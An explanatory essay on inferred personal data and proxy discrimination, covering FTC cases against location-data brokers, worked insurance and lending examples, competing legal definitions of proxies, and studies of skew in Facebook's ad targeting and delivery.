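People who leave an income question blank keep the answer private only if nobody can work it out from other data. A correct inference takes away their choice about whether to disclose it. They may also be labelled with an income that isn't theirs, without knowing that the label exists. Companies have sold inferences like these, as a series of cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows.

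In January 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with InMarket Media, which ran a shopping rewards app and a shopping list app. InMarket had also placed its tracking software in more than 300 apps made by others. It compared users' movements with a list of shops and other places, then sorted the users into nearly 2,000 audiences for advertisers, including "parents of preschoolers", "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy".

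According to the FTC's *InMarket Media LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), InMarket's own apps asked for location data so that users could earn points or receive shopping reminders. The apps did not mention that InMarket would use the data for advertising, combine them with purchased information or keep them for up to five years. The FTC alleged that InMarket had collected and kept the data unfairly and had deceived users about why it collected the data. The settlement bans InMarket from selling precise location data.

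Other cases show how widely location data circulate. The data broker Gravy Analytics claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones, according to the complaint that FTC commissioner Holyoak summarised in December 2024. Another broker, Mobilewalla, took part in the automated auctions where advertisers bid to show someone an ad. Each listing can include a phone's advertising identifier and exact position. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept this information even when it lost the auction, then combined it with other data to identify people.

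Kochava, a third broker, also sold income data. Court documents describe its products as including location, gender, age, ethnicity, income and political affiliation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026) reports that the FTC alleged Kochava connected names, home addresses and phone numbers with precise locations. Kochava agreed to settle in May 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations.

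Before the settlement, Kochava argued that none of the FTC's examples of harm involved the company's data. The court held in 2024 that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury under the FTC Act, and that the agency needs to show only that harm is likely, as three former federal officials explain in Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*. On this view, selling a detailed profile can be harmful before anyone uses it to stalk a person or refuse them a loan.

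These cases protect people less from inferences about wealth than the "wealthy and not healthy" label might suggest. The InMarket settlement prohibits products that categorise people by their visits to sensitive places, such as cancer clinics, churches, union offices and homeless shelters. Its list does not include places that indicate wealth, such as expensive shops or golf clubs. InMarket would still need consent to use its apps' location data, but the settlement would allow it to put someone who agreed in a "wealthy" audience.

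The restrictions also apply only to precise locations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which contains the Kochava settlement, excludes data that reveal only a postal code or a census block with a radius of at least 1,850 feet. A circle of that size covers about one square kilometre, and many block groups in a dense city are smaller. A broker could therefore make a phone's home location coarse enough to fall outside the order's definition and still attach a neighbourhood income estimate to it.

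The former officials also point out that the Kochava order restricts selling and sharing sensitive location data but not using it internally. A broker can still use the data to sort people into groups and decide which advertisements or offers they receive. FTC staff have also found inferred data among the inputs to tools that influence prices.

### Why inferred labels are hard to correct

An inferred income is harder to challenge than a wrong birth date in a company's records. The person has to discover that the estimate exists, find the company that made it and trace everyone who bought it. The Kochava order helps with the last step by requiring Kochava's subsidiary to tell people, if they ask, who received their location data. But proving the estimate wrong may require the person to reveal their real income, which they wanted to keep private.

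There may be no label to correct, because a company can delete an "estimated income" column and still recover income from a stored embedding. The InMarket settlement addresses a similar problem by requiring the company to delete its old location data and any products made from them, unless it gets consent or makes the data anonymous or non-sensitive. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) also reports that some states now ban the sale of precise location data, and that Californians can send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers.

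A wrong label can also affect decisions even when a company has better evidence. In the Shenzhen study, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict where people would go next from a list of 100 places. Adding each person's true age, gender, occupation and income to their movement history did not noticeably improve the predictions. Replacing these attributes with another person's lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, even though GPT-5 still had the correct movement history.

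### If the original data were public or given with consent

Companies can reply that they only draw conclusions from lawfully obtained information. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, makes a careful case for this position. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported most of the charges against Gravy and Mobilewalla but objected to the charge that they had acted unfairly by sorting people into sensitive categories.

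Ferguson compares the brokers to a private investigator who follows someone along public streets. An investigator who sees the person enter a church and a hospital may legally conclude that the person is religious and ill, and sell that conclusion, but may not trespass or plant cameras. Ferguson argues that the FTC Act similarly restricts how companies obtain data, while laws against discrimination restrict certain uses of the conclusions, for example in employment and housing.

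He also thinks that any list of sensitive categories will be arbitrary. The FTC's complaint mentioned attending a political protest, which is a public act, but not gun ownership, which many Americans would want to keep private. The InMarket list omits wealth, which supports his point.

The comparison with an investigator holds less well for cost. Following one person for a week is expensive, which limits how many people an investigator will follow and means there is usually a reason for choosing them. A broker can examine a billion phones without suspecting any of their owners. Combining observations can also reveal more about a person. Tsaprazlis and colleagues cite the finding that postal code, birth date and gender together can identify 87% of Americans, although none of these facts would identify them alone. People who reveal each fact separately may not realize what the combination shows.

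Consent is a weak justification for these predictions if people do not know what they are agreeing to. InMarket's users agreed to share their locations for a shopping list, not to have their wealth and health judged. Publishing a photograph does not imply agreement to such judgements either. When Li and colleagues surveyed 569 people, 82.6% were very or somewhat concerned that others would use their public posts to infer private information or make a profit. Concern is easy to express in a survey, and many of these people presumably still post, but it is hard to interpret their posts as permission.

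Ferguson accepts much of this. He writes that companies should treat conclusions drawn from personal data like the data themselves and get adequate consent to collect, use and sell them. Applied strictly, his rule would protect income better than the FTC's lists of sensitive places, because it covers every conclusion. Jurisdictions differ on whether their privacy laws already treat conclusions this way.

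But even this rule would not cover an estimate based only on a neighbourhood. A company can make one for any address, including that of someone who has never owned a smartphone or posted a photograph. Refusing consent would not change the estimate, because none of the data came from that person. A ban on making such estimates would also stop governments from using them to find poor districts. A narrower rule could allow neighbourhood estimates but restrict who may apply them to a named customer, and for which decisions.

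## How a decision model uses an attribute it was never given

A pricing or lending model's output can depend on a person's group even if the model never produces a label for that group. This requires only inputs that carry information about the group and past outcomes that differ between groups. An investigator would then have no label to find, unlike with the labels and profiles that InMarket and Kochava sold.

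### The arithmetic of a missing attribute

Suppose an insurer's customers belong to two groups of equal size. Yearly claims average 100 per customer in group A and 200 in group B, wherever the customer lives. The insurer doesn't record which group a customer belongs to, but it has an embedding of each customer's address. The embedding distinguishes only two neighbourhoods, Hillside and Riverside, which have equal numbers of customers. Group B makes up 20% of the customers in Hillside and 80% in Riverside.

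A model trained on past claims will predict the average for each neighbourhood:

Hillside: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120

Riverside: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180

These are the prices if the insurer charges only enough to cover expected claims, not its expenses. Riverside customers pay 50% more than Hillside customers because of a characteristic that nobody recorded.

The general formula is:

E[Y | X] = Σₛ E[Y | X, s] × P(s | X)

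The most accurate prediction of an outcome Y from a model's inputs X alone is the average of E[Y | X, s] across groups s, weighted by P(s | X). E[Y | X, s] is the average outcome for members of group s who have those inputs, and P(s | X) is the inferred probability that someone with those inputs belongs to group s. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity to explain proxy discrimination and calls the price based on X alone the "unawareness price".

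*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out that the inference is implicit in that price. Past claims in Riverside average 180 because of who lives there, and the model can reproduce that average without calculating the probability that a customer belongs to group B.

The identity also shows when leaving out the group makes no difference. If customers with the same inputs have the same expected claims whichever group they belong to, the weights don't affect the price, because they add up to 1 and multiply the same number. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) gives essentially this condition for the unawareness price to need no correction. If the inputs carry no information about the group, every customer gets the same weights, so nobody's price depends on an inference about their group.

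The table shows what members of each group pay on average under three pricing rules.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer records the group | 100 | 200 |
| Insurer uses the embedding | 132 | 168 |
| Insurer charges everyone the same | 150 | 150 |

The embedding reproduces 36% of the price gap that pricing by group would produce. The R² for predicting group membership from neighbourhood is also 36%, and the two figures always match when claims depend only on the group. If the shares of group B were 5% and 95%, the prices would be 105 and 195, and the gap would be 81% of the gap under group pricing. Leaving out the group therefore reduces the gap less when the other data predict group membership better.

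In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) reach the same conclusion about real systems. They argue that banning obvious proxies, such as postal codes, mostly leads a model to rely on less obvious ones, because it is trained to use anything that recovers the missing information.

Which group is worse off depends on what its prices are compared with. On average, members of group B pay 18 more than they would under a single price for everyone, but 32 less than their expected claims. Members of group A pay 32 more than their expected claims on average. The largest overcharge falls on group A customers in Riverside, who pay 180 and claim 100.

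### The same prices on a flood plain

Now suppose that group membership has no effect on claims, but Riverside lies on a flood plain. Claims average 180 per customer in Riverside and 120 in Hillside, whatever the customer's group. The groups are split between the neighbourhoods as before.

The prices are again 120 and 180, and the group averages 132 and 168. The insurer could not tell the flood example from the group example using addresses and average claims alone. It would have to record customers' groups and compare claims within a neighbourhood. In Riverside, groups A and B would claim 100 and 200 respectively in the group example, but 180 each in the flood example.

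Real neighbourhoods usually combine the two, as redlined areas did. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023) point out in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* that area-level figures make it hard to separate a legitimate charge for a house's condition from a discriminatory one for its owner's ethnicity.

### What counts as proxy discrimination

Most researchers require more than correlation before they call a variable a proxy for a protected attribute, but they disagree about what else is needed. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) shows why correlation alone is too broad a test. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is correlated with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a stand-in for race. Correlations also depend on the population. A variable could be unrelated to race across the state of Georgia but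 closely related to it in Atlanta.

In deliberate masking, a firm uses a neutral-looking variable to single out a group it may not target openly. On the oldest view, proxy discrimination requires this intent. Prince and Schwarcz's main example is redlining by banks and insurers that kept avoiding Black neighbourhoods after laws barred them from considering race. In the 1950s, insurance textbooks had told underwriters to find out an applicant's race.

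Under this definition, whether the insurer is masking depends on its intent in both examples. An insurer that uses neighbourhood only because it predicts claims is not masking, even in the group example, but one that leaves the flood plain in order to lose its group B customers is, even though the flood risk is real.

Prince and Schwarcz do not require intent. They define a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination if it is useful at least partly because it has that effect. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for Black Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts early death because many members have a family history of these cancers. The model is therefore using membership as a proxy for genetic risk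 and probably not for race, even though most of the people who pay more are Black.

Prince and Schwarcz's test is to control for the protected attribute and see whether the variable still predicts the outcome. It doesn't in the group example, because members of group A claim 100 in both neighbourhoods, but in the flood example it predicts as well as before. Prince and Schwarcz would therefore find proxy discrimination only in the group example, as would Lindholm and colleagues.

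They also distinguish three reasons why a protected attribute may be predictive:

| Reason | Example | Effect of better data |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute causes the outcome | The gene for Huntington's disease | The model finds better proxies for the attribute |
| It tracks a cause that is hard to measure | Sex, which tracks how carefully young people drive | Proxying may stop once sensors record driving |
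| It tracks a measurable cause missing from the data | Sex, where a job requires height | Proxying can stop if the firm records height |

All three can apply at once. For example, sex predicts lifespan partly through hormones, partly through social roles that are hard to measure, and partly through smoking, which an insurer can ask about.

**Causal paths.** *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) begins with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Someone must then decide which variables are acceptable reasons for a decision and which are proxies. The paper's example of an acceptable reason is choice of department at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. If choice of department is an acceptable reason, an effect of sex that passes through it is not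 discrimination.

A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the decision unless it passes through an acceptable reason. On the more permissive view, only paths through a proxy, such as a name or the language spoken at home, are objectionable. A decision R is then free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

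The "do" means someone sets the proxy to a value instead of observing it, as when a researcher changes only the name on a job application. Changing a customer's neighbourhood from Hillside to Riverside raises the price by 60 in both examples. Both therefore involve proxy discrimination if neighbourhood counts as a proxy, but neither does if people accept neighbourhood as a reason for the price difference.

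Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that observed data alone are not generally enough to determine whether the most accurate predictor contains an objectionable causal path, even when everyone's group is recorded and people agree on which reasons are acceptable. This is because different causal diagrams can produce exactly the same data. Ruling some of them out requires further assumptions about how causes appear in data.

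Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search inside the program for an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also affects the result. They give the example of a bank that hides redlining by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. The program still sorts applicants by the racial make-up of their postal codes, but an audit of the approvals alone would miss this because the extra offers make approvals unrelated to race.

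Datta and colleagues count a variable as a proxy for a protected attribute only if each predicts the other. They require this because enough inputs, taken together, could predict almost any attribute, so a one-way rule would forbid most models. Under their rule, if a bank groups postal codes in a way unrelated to race, it may use them even though they could reveal race.

In both examples, the step that separates Riverside from Hillside is associated with the group and changes the price. Datta and colleagues would call this "proxy use" if the association were strong enough. It becomes proxy discrimination only if a person judges the use unacceptable.

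### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Group example | Flood example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate masking | Depends | Depends | The insurer's motive |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | No | Whether neighbourhood still predicts claims within each group |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Depends | Depends | Whether people accept neighbourhood as a reason |
| Datta and colleagues | Depends | Depends | Whether a person judges the proxy use acceptable |

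Only Prince and Schwarcz's account separates the two examples without a further judgement about motives or acceptable reasons. That makes it attractive to an insurer or regulator, but applying it requires data on the protected attribute. The test can also mislead when two inputs are nearly identical. Tschantz describes a ridge regression with two inputs that both match the outcome exactly. Either input alone gets a weight of about 1, and together they get about 0.5 each. An auditor who starts with one input and adds the second will see the first one's weight halve, and may conclude that the first was only a proxy for the second. Starting with the second input would lead to the opposite conclusion.

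The two technical definitions can also conflict. Suppose an insurer adds 20 to the price for a Riverside address and subtracts 20 for a burglar alarm, and the city has fitted alarms in every Riverside home and nowhere else. Changing only the address changes the price, so the address has influence in Datta and colleagues' sense. But moving a home to Riverside also gives it an alarm, so its price stays the same and Kilbertus and colleagues would find no discrimination.

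Kilbertus and colleagues also require the protected attribute to be a cause of the proxy. Tschantz objects that a proxy can be useful even if it only shares a cause with its target. For example, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to collect shopping trolleys. Good health affects both willingness and medical costs, although neither causes the other.

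Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to a group of related concerns and has no single correct definition. A finding of proxy discrimination is therefore informative to a company or court only if it includes the definition used. The group example is objectionable under most definitions if the law bars the insurer from using the group, while the flood example is objectionable only if there is a further reason to object.

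### Why embeddings make the problem harder

With ordinary data, people can argue about a named variable, such as a postal code. The numbers in an embedding may not have names. A price can also depend on group membership through a weighted sum of all 64 numbers, even if no single number is closely related to the group.

This makes several of the definitions hard to apply. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition requires someone to label each variable as a proxy or an acceptable reason, but it is unclear what the 17th number in an embedding is a reason for, or what changing it alone would mean in the world. Datta and colleagues' definition requires a step in the program that corresponds to the group, and a regression may contain no step that a person would recognise as one. Location is also correlated with several protected attributes (Saxena and colleagues list race, national origin and gender),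 so the same 64 numbers may contain several overlapping proxies.

Here is an example of an embedding that reveals group membership only in combination with other data. Suppose one of its numbers separates dense districts from spread-out ones, and the insurer separately records the city. These are the shares of customers who belong to group B, in four areas of equal size:

| City | Dense districts | Spread-out districts |
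|---|---|---|
| Northport | 80% | 20% |
| Southport | 20% | 80% |

Group B makes up half of the customers in dense districts, half in spread-out districts, and half in each city, so neither the embedding nor the city alone predicts a customer's group. A model that has both can again charge 120 in some districts and 180 in others.

A linear model that adds separate effects for density and city could not price by group here, because the relationship between density and group reverses between cities. Boosted trees could do so, and an embedding can also combine the variables in advance. Blier-Wong notes that an embedding calculated only from variables an insurer already has adds no information, but may make an existing proxy relationship easier for a limited model to use. If an encoder's training happened to produce a number that is high in Northport's dense districts and Southport's spread-out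 ones, even a linear model could use it to price by group.

Companies also reuse encoders. An insurer might use one geographic embedding to set premiums, estimate the cost of open claims and calculate its total exposure to a storm. Blier-Wong points out that these uses may have different rules on permitted information, so sharing an encoder can pass information to a model that isn't allowed to use it. If the provider releases a new version of the encoder, the proxy information in all of these models may change at once. Those who make decisions with the encoder may not know what it encodes, and its developers usually don't know which decisions it will be used for.

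### Accuracy as a justification

Insurers can reply that predicting risk accurately is their job. Charpentier and colleagues quote the legal scholar Ronen Avraham, who argues that insurance depends on distinguishing risky customers from safe ones, but that risk is often correlated with the characteristics lawmakers want insurers to ignore.

In the flood example, if the insurer charged everyone 150, Hillside customers would pay 30 more than their expected claims. A competitor could offer them 130 and still make a profit. Once they left, the original insurer would have only Riverside customers and would have to charge them 180 anyway. In Blier-Wong's roof example, a competitor whose image model can identify sound roofs attracts their owners in the same way. An insurer that gives up an accurate predictor may therefore lose customers without helping anyone for long, unless its competitors have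 to give it up too.

A rule that requires equal prices for different groups would also forbid factors that have nothing to do with group membership. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which the protected attribute adds no information about claims once the insurer knows the other factors. The natural price still fails three common tests of fairness between groups. One test, which requires prices to be statistically independent of the group, would prevent an insurer from using a factor whose correlation with the group is only 0.1 among its customers. A competitor whose customers happened to show no correlation could use the same factor.

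The argument is much weaker in the group example. If accuracy justified charging 120 and 180, it would be an even stronger reason to record each customer's group and charge 100 and 200, since those prices are more accurate. Anyone who supports a ban on using the group has already decided that accuracy is not enough. Prince and Schwarcz make this point about laws that forbid the use of truly predictive traits, such as the US ban on health insurers' use of genetic tests. These laws are meant to prevent certain outcomes for the people concerned, and a proxy can produce the same outcomes. Someone who cannot get a job because of a worrying test result is no better off if the employer's software inferred the result from shopping habits.

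The most accurate price available may also be wrong for individuals. In the group example, every customer's price differs from their expected claims, by 20 for most customers and by 80 for the rest. An insurer that cares about accuracy has a reason to look for the actual cause, such as the height of a house above the river or the way a person drives. Measuring these causes better can reduce proxying when the group is only a stand-in for them, but not when the protected trait is itself the cause, as with Huntington's disease.

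According to Tschantz, the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole argue that one harm of open discrimination is that it reinforces hostile attitudes. A proxy that nobody has noticed cannot do this, so they hesitate to condemn it until someone discovers why it works. Their position gives firms a reason not to investigate their own models. Tschantz contrasts this view with a proposal by Daniel Westreich and James Grimmelmann, who would require an employer to explain why its model predicts job performance and would otherwise presume that the model relies on the protected attribute. Their rule would reward firms for examining their models, but firms that use embeddings would find it hard to meet, since they may be unable to explain a prediction even when its cause is innocent.

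An accurate price can also pass on earlier discrimination, as the HOLC grades could. If members of group B live on the flood plain because lenders once refused them mortgages elsewhere, that is a good argument for public flood defences or subsidised cover, but a weaker one for leaving the flood risk out of the price, which would also encourage people to build there.

### Income as a relevant factor and a stand-in for race

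Income is harder to classify than flood risk or group membership. A lender has an obvious reason to consider whether a borrower can afford the repayments. Income may matter in insurance too. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that poorer customers may be more likely to claim for losses only slightly above their deductible. They also write that US insurers generally may not price by income, so an insurer's model could use credit scores as a proxy for income, race or both. They consider this plausible but not well supported by the evidence, which suggests that credit scores predict claims because they reflect how careful people are. A study co-written by Schwarcz found that one insurer's credit-based scores were not a proxy for income in predicting car insurance claims.

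Whether a company knows people's incomes or infers them from their neighbourhoods can make a large difference. Suppose expected losses on a loan are 100 for borrowers with high incomes and 200 for those with low incomes, whatever their race. There are 100 borrowers in each of two racial groups, living in two neighbourhoods:

| Borrowers | Better-off neighbourhood | Poorer neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
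| Group A, high income | 70 | 0 |
| Group A, low income | 20 | 10 |
| Group B, high income | 10 | 30 |
| Group B, low income | 0 | 60 |

Most of the prosperous members of group B live in the poorer neighbourhood, as in the research cited by Saxena and colleagues on Black families with incomes above $100,000. A lender that knows only the neighbourhood will charge its average loss, which is 120 in the better-off neighbourhood and 170 in the poorer one. These are the average charges:

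| Borrowers | Lender knows income | Lender knows only neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 100 | 120 |
| Group B, high income | 100 | 158 |
| Group A, low income | 200 | 137 |
| Group B, low income | 200 | 170 |
| All of group A | 130 | 125 |
| All of group B | 160 | 165 |

When the lender knows incomes, group B pays 30 more on average than group A because more of its members have low incomes. People with the same income pay the same. When the lender uses neighbourhood instead, the gap between the groups grows to 40, and high-income members of group B pay 38 more than members of group A with the same income and the same risk.

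Prince and Schwarcz's test would not detect this as proxy discrimination by race, because controlling for race strengthens rather than weakens the link between neighbourhood and losses. The difference between the neighbourhoods rises from 50 to 78 within group A and 67 within group B. Neighbourhood is useful to the lender because it reveals income, and the racial difference among people with equal incomes is a by-product of segregation. The causal approach does detect it. Even if people accept income as a reason for the price, race also affects the price by influencing where people with the same income live.

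This example favours the causal definition for estimates based on location, although applying it requires agreement about why people live where they do. It also shows that "we only estimate income" is an incomplete defence, because the lender would still have to show how its errors differ between racial groups at the same income. It would also help to know whether the estimate predicts income better than it predicts race. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for this kind of comparison. The satellite embeddings that Hendrix and colleagues tested might do badly on a similar test, because they predicted minority share far better than unemployment.

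A lender can avoid much of the problem by asking for proof of income, as lenders often do. The recorded figure is more accurate than a neighbourhood estimate, and using it treats borrowers with equal incomes equally. People who accept income as a reason for the price will accept the remaining gap of 30, but others may object because earlier discrimination in schooling and work could have lowered group B's incomes.

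## Advertising, recommendations and personalised prices

Advertising can exclude people before they can apply for a flat, job or loan, because those who never see the advertisement may not know it is available. This can happen without anyone naming a group to exclude. An advertiser can choose postal codes or purchased audience segments, or ask a platform to find people who resemble its existing customers. The platform's delivery algorithm can also learn who tends to respond to an advertisement and show it mostly to them.

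### Choosing places and segments

Facebook used to let advertisers hide an advertisement from everyone in particular areas, either by drawing a red line on a map or by grouping ZIP codes, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm. A landlord could have chosen the areas using published income figures or a model's estimates. Location data brokers sell segments, such as "wealthy and not healthy", that let advertisers make similar choices about individual people.

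Facebook restricted these choices in a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target by age, gender, "cultural affinity" or ZIP code, and had to include everyone within a minimum distance of any place they chose (Insurance Journal, 2019). *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026 by Facebook's parent company, Meta, sets this distance at 15 miles in the United States and doesn't allow advertisers to exclude places. A circle that size covers about 700 square miles, so in most cities it includes both rich and poor districts. The rules now cover other financial products as well as credit, but not ads for private schools or grocery delivery services.

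### Finding people who resemble existing customers

An advertiser can also upload a list of its customers and ask for similar people. Facebook's tool for this is called Lookalike Audiences. Its exact method is not public, but a simple version needs only an embedding of each user:

1. Average the embeddings of the existing customers.
2. Measure how far every other user's embedding is from that average.
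3. Show the advertisement to the closest users.

If c is the average and u is a user's embedding, the distance is:

d(u) = √ Σⱼ (uⱼ − cⱼ)²

Suppose three customers have the embeddings (8, 2), (7, 3) and (6, 4), so the average is (7, 3). The advertiser wants two more people like them. The platform does not have the data in the last column of this invented table.

| User | Embedding | Distance from the average | Graduates in the user's neighbourhood |
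|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6, 3) | 1.0 | 60% |
| Q | (8, 4) | 1.4 | 65% |
| R | (4, 7) | 5.0 | 25% |
| S | (2, 8) | 7.1 | 15% |

The platform picks P and Q. If the existing customers are mostly graduates and the embedding carries information about education, the new audience will probably be mostly graduates too.

Keeping only the users with the highest similarity scores turns a moderate difference between groups into a very large one. Suppose two equal-sized groups have scores that follow bell curves, with averages one standard deviation apart. The higher-scoring group makes up about 87% of the top 10% and about 95% of the top 1%. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience of between 1% and 10% of a country's population.

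The 2019 settlement allowed a modified version of the tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit advertisements. It could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code, but could still use region, profession and field of study.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether removing these fields made the audiences more balanced. They used voter records to make source lists of 10,000 people whose gender, age and race were known, and had Facebook build a Lookalike Audience and a Special Ad Audience from each list. They then ran the same advertisement for Google's search engine to both audiences. When the source list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the Lookalike Audience and 91.2% of those who saw it through the Special Ad Audience,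 even though the Special Ad tool could not use gender.

Facebook doesn't report the race of an audience, so the researchers uploaded separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters in North Carolina. They then used Facebook's estimates of how many people an advertisement could reach to work out what share of each list was in each audience.

| Source list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
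|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this comparison, removing the fields made the imbalance worse. Black voters were 3.8 times as likely as white voters to be in the Lookalike audience built from Black voters, and 5.1 times as likely to be in the Special Ad audience. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 source lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller for Special Ad Audiences but remained. The test covers only people on the voter lists, who were a small part of each audience.

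Sapiezynski and colleagues also simulated an employer seeking people like its current staff. They built one Special Ad audience from Facebook employees and another from random phone numbers. Men made up 88% of the people who were shown the job advertisement in the first audience and 54% of those shown the same advertisement in the second. An employer who used the tool to avoid bias would have recruited from an audience much like its existing workforce. The researchers do not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaking the settlement. This result is expected when a tool omits an attribute, in this case gender, that the remaining data largely reveal.

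Meta no longer offers similar audiences for housing, job or financial advertisements, but it accepts some uploaded customer lists. A company could calculate the distances itself and upload a list of the closest people, if the list passed Meta's eligibility check.

### Learning who responds

Even if an advertiser targets everyone, the platform still has to decide who sees the advertisement. Facebook holds an automated auction each time it has space to fill, and the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

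total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a landlord bids $5 per click, and the platform predicts that 2% of people in Hillside and 1.5% of people in Riverside will click. If we ignore the quality score, the advertisement is worth 10 cents in Hillside and 7.5 cents in Riverside. If the best competing advertisement is worth 8 cents everywhere, this difference of half a percentage point means the landlord wins every auction in Hillside and none in Riverside. If group B makes up 20% of Hillside and 80% of Riverside, as in the insurance examples, only 20% of the people who see the advertisement will belong to group B, although the landlord targeted both groups equally.

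Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, looked for this effect in Facebook's real auctions. They ran sets of advertisements that differed only in content, with the same timing, budget and target audience, so that all the advertisements in a set faced the same competition. To estimate viewers' race, they targeted white voters in some parts of North Carolina and Black voters in others, then used Facebook's reports of where people saw each advertisement. About 10% of the views came from outside these areas and could not be assigned to a race.

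Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while advertisements for janitor jobs reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. The Black share of the audience for housing advertisements ranged from 51% to over 72%, depending on the type of property and its implied price.

These differences appeared as soon as an advertisement began to run, so the algorithm was probably not just adapting to what men and women clicked on. The researchers also uploaded pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square. Among all US users, men still made up about 60% of those shown the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% of those shown the "female" ones. People could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been analysing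 the images and predicting who would be interested.

Ali and colleagues also found that the share of men in the audience fell when they raised the daily budget from $1 to $50. They were testing an earlier suggestion that women are more expensive to reach because more advertisers compete for them. A small landlord or employer may therefore reach a different audience from a large one running the same advertisement.

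The experiments establish that the platform steers advertisements by content, but they don't identify which user data it relies on or show that anyone missed a job. One possible defence of this steering is that it matches people with things they want. That is reasonable for an advertisement listing the year's best country music albums, which reached an audience that was 80% white. It is a weaker defence for job advertisements, because past responses partly reflect who had access to which jobs before.

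Researchers have found similar results in Europe. In Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), the lawyer Berty Bannor describes how the campaign group Global Witness paid to run real job vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures, and Facebook still showed them selectively by gender. Bannor says the Dutch human rights institute has confirmed that Meta's delivery of job advertisements discriminates by sex.

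### The housing case against Facebook

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over the targeting options it offered advertisers and its own delivery algorithms, and the parties settled at once. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to bring the audience that sees a housing advertisement closer to the audience the advertiser targeted. Meta denied any wrongdoing, according to the settlement text (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022).

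Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how VRS works. It compares each group's share of an advertisement's views with that group's share of all the advertisements recently shown to the targeted users:

variance = ½ × Σ over groups |expected share − actual share|

In the earlier example, the landlord's advertisement has an expected share of 50% for each group and actual shares of 80% and 20%. Its variance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 30%, which means 30% of its views would have to move from one group to the other to match the expected shares.

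VRS moves them by changing bids. A 10% higher bid in Riverside would raise the value of the landlord's advertisement there from 7.5 to 8.25 cents, enough to win. Meta measures racial variance by estimating users' races from their surnames and ZIP codes. The software that adjusts bids receives an embedding of the viewer and the latest variance measurement, but not the viewer's race or gender. It can correct a racial imbalance only if the embedding contains information about race, so VRS depends on the same kind of proxy that can cause the imbalance.

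The settlement required racial variance of 10% or less for 81% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and gender variance of 10% or less for 91.7% of them. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, verified that Meta met these targets from May to August 2024. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the government's consent. Guidehouse checked the calculations using figures that Meta supplied, and ran no test advertisements.

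Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products and services such as hair care, golf, education and insurance, and labelled one of each pair as housing to turn VRS on. In all 18 pairs used to measure racial variance, it was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the expected shares from the average audience of the VRS advertisements, which makes VRS look somewhat better than an independent baseline might. But the change in who saw the advertisements doesn't depend on that estimate. The audience for the hair-care advertisement, which featured a product stereotypically associated with Black women, was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

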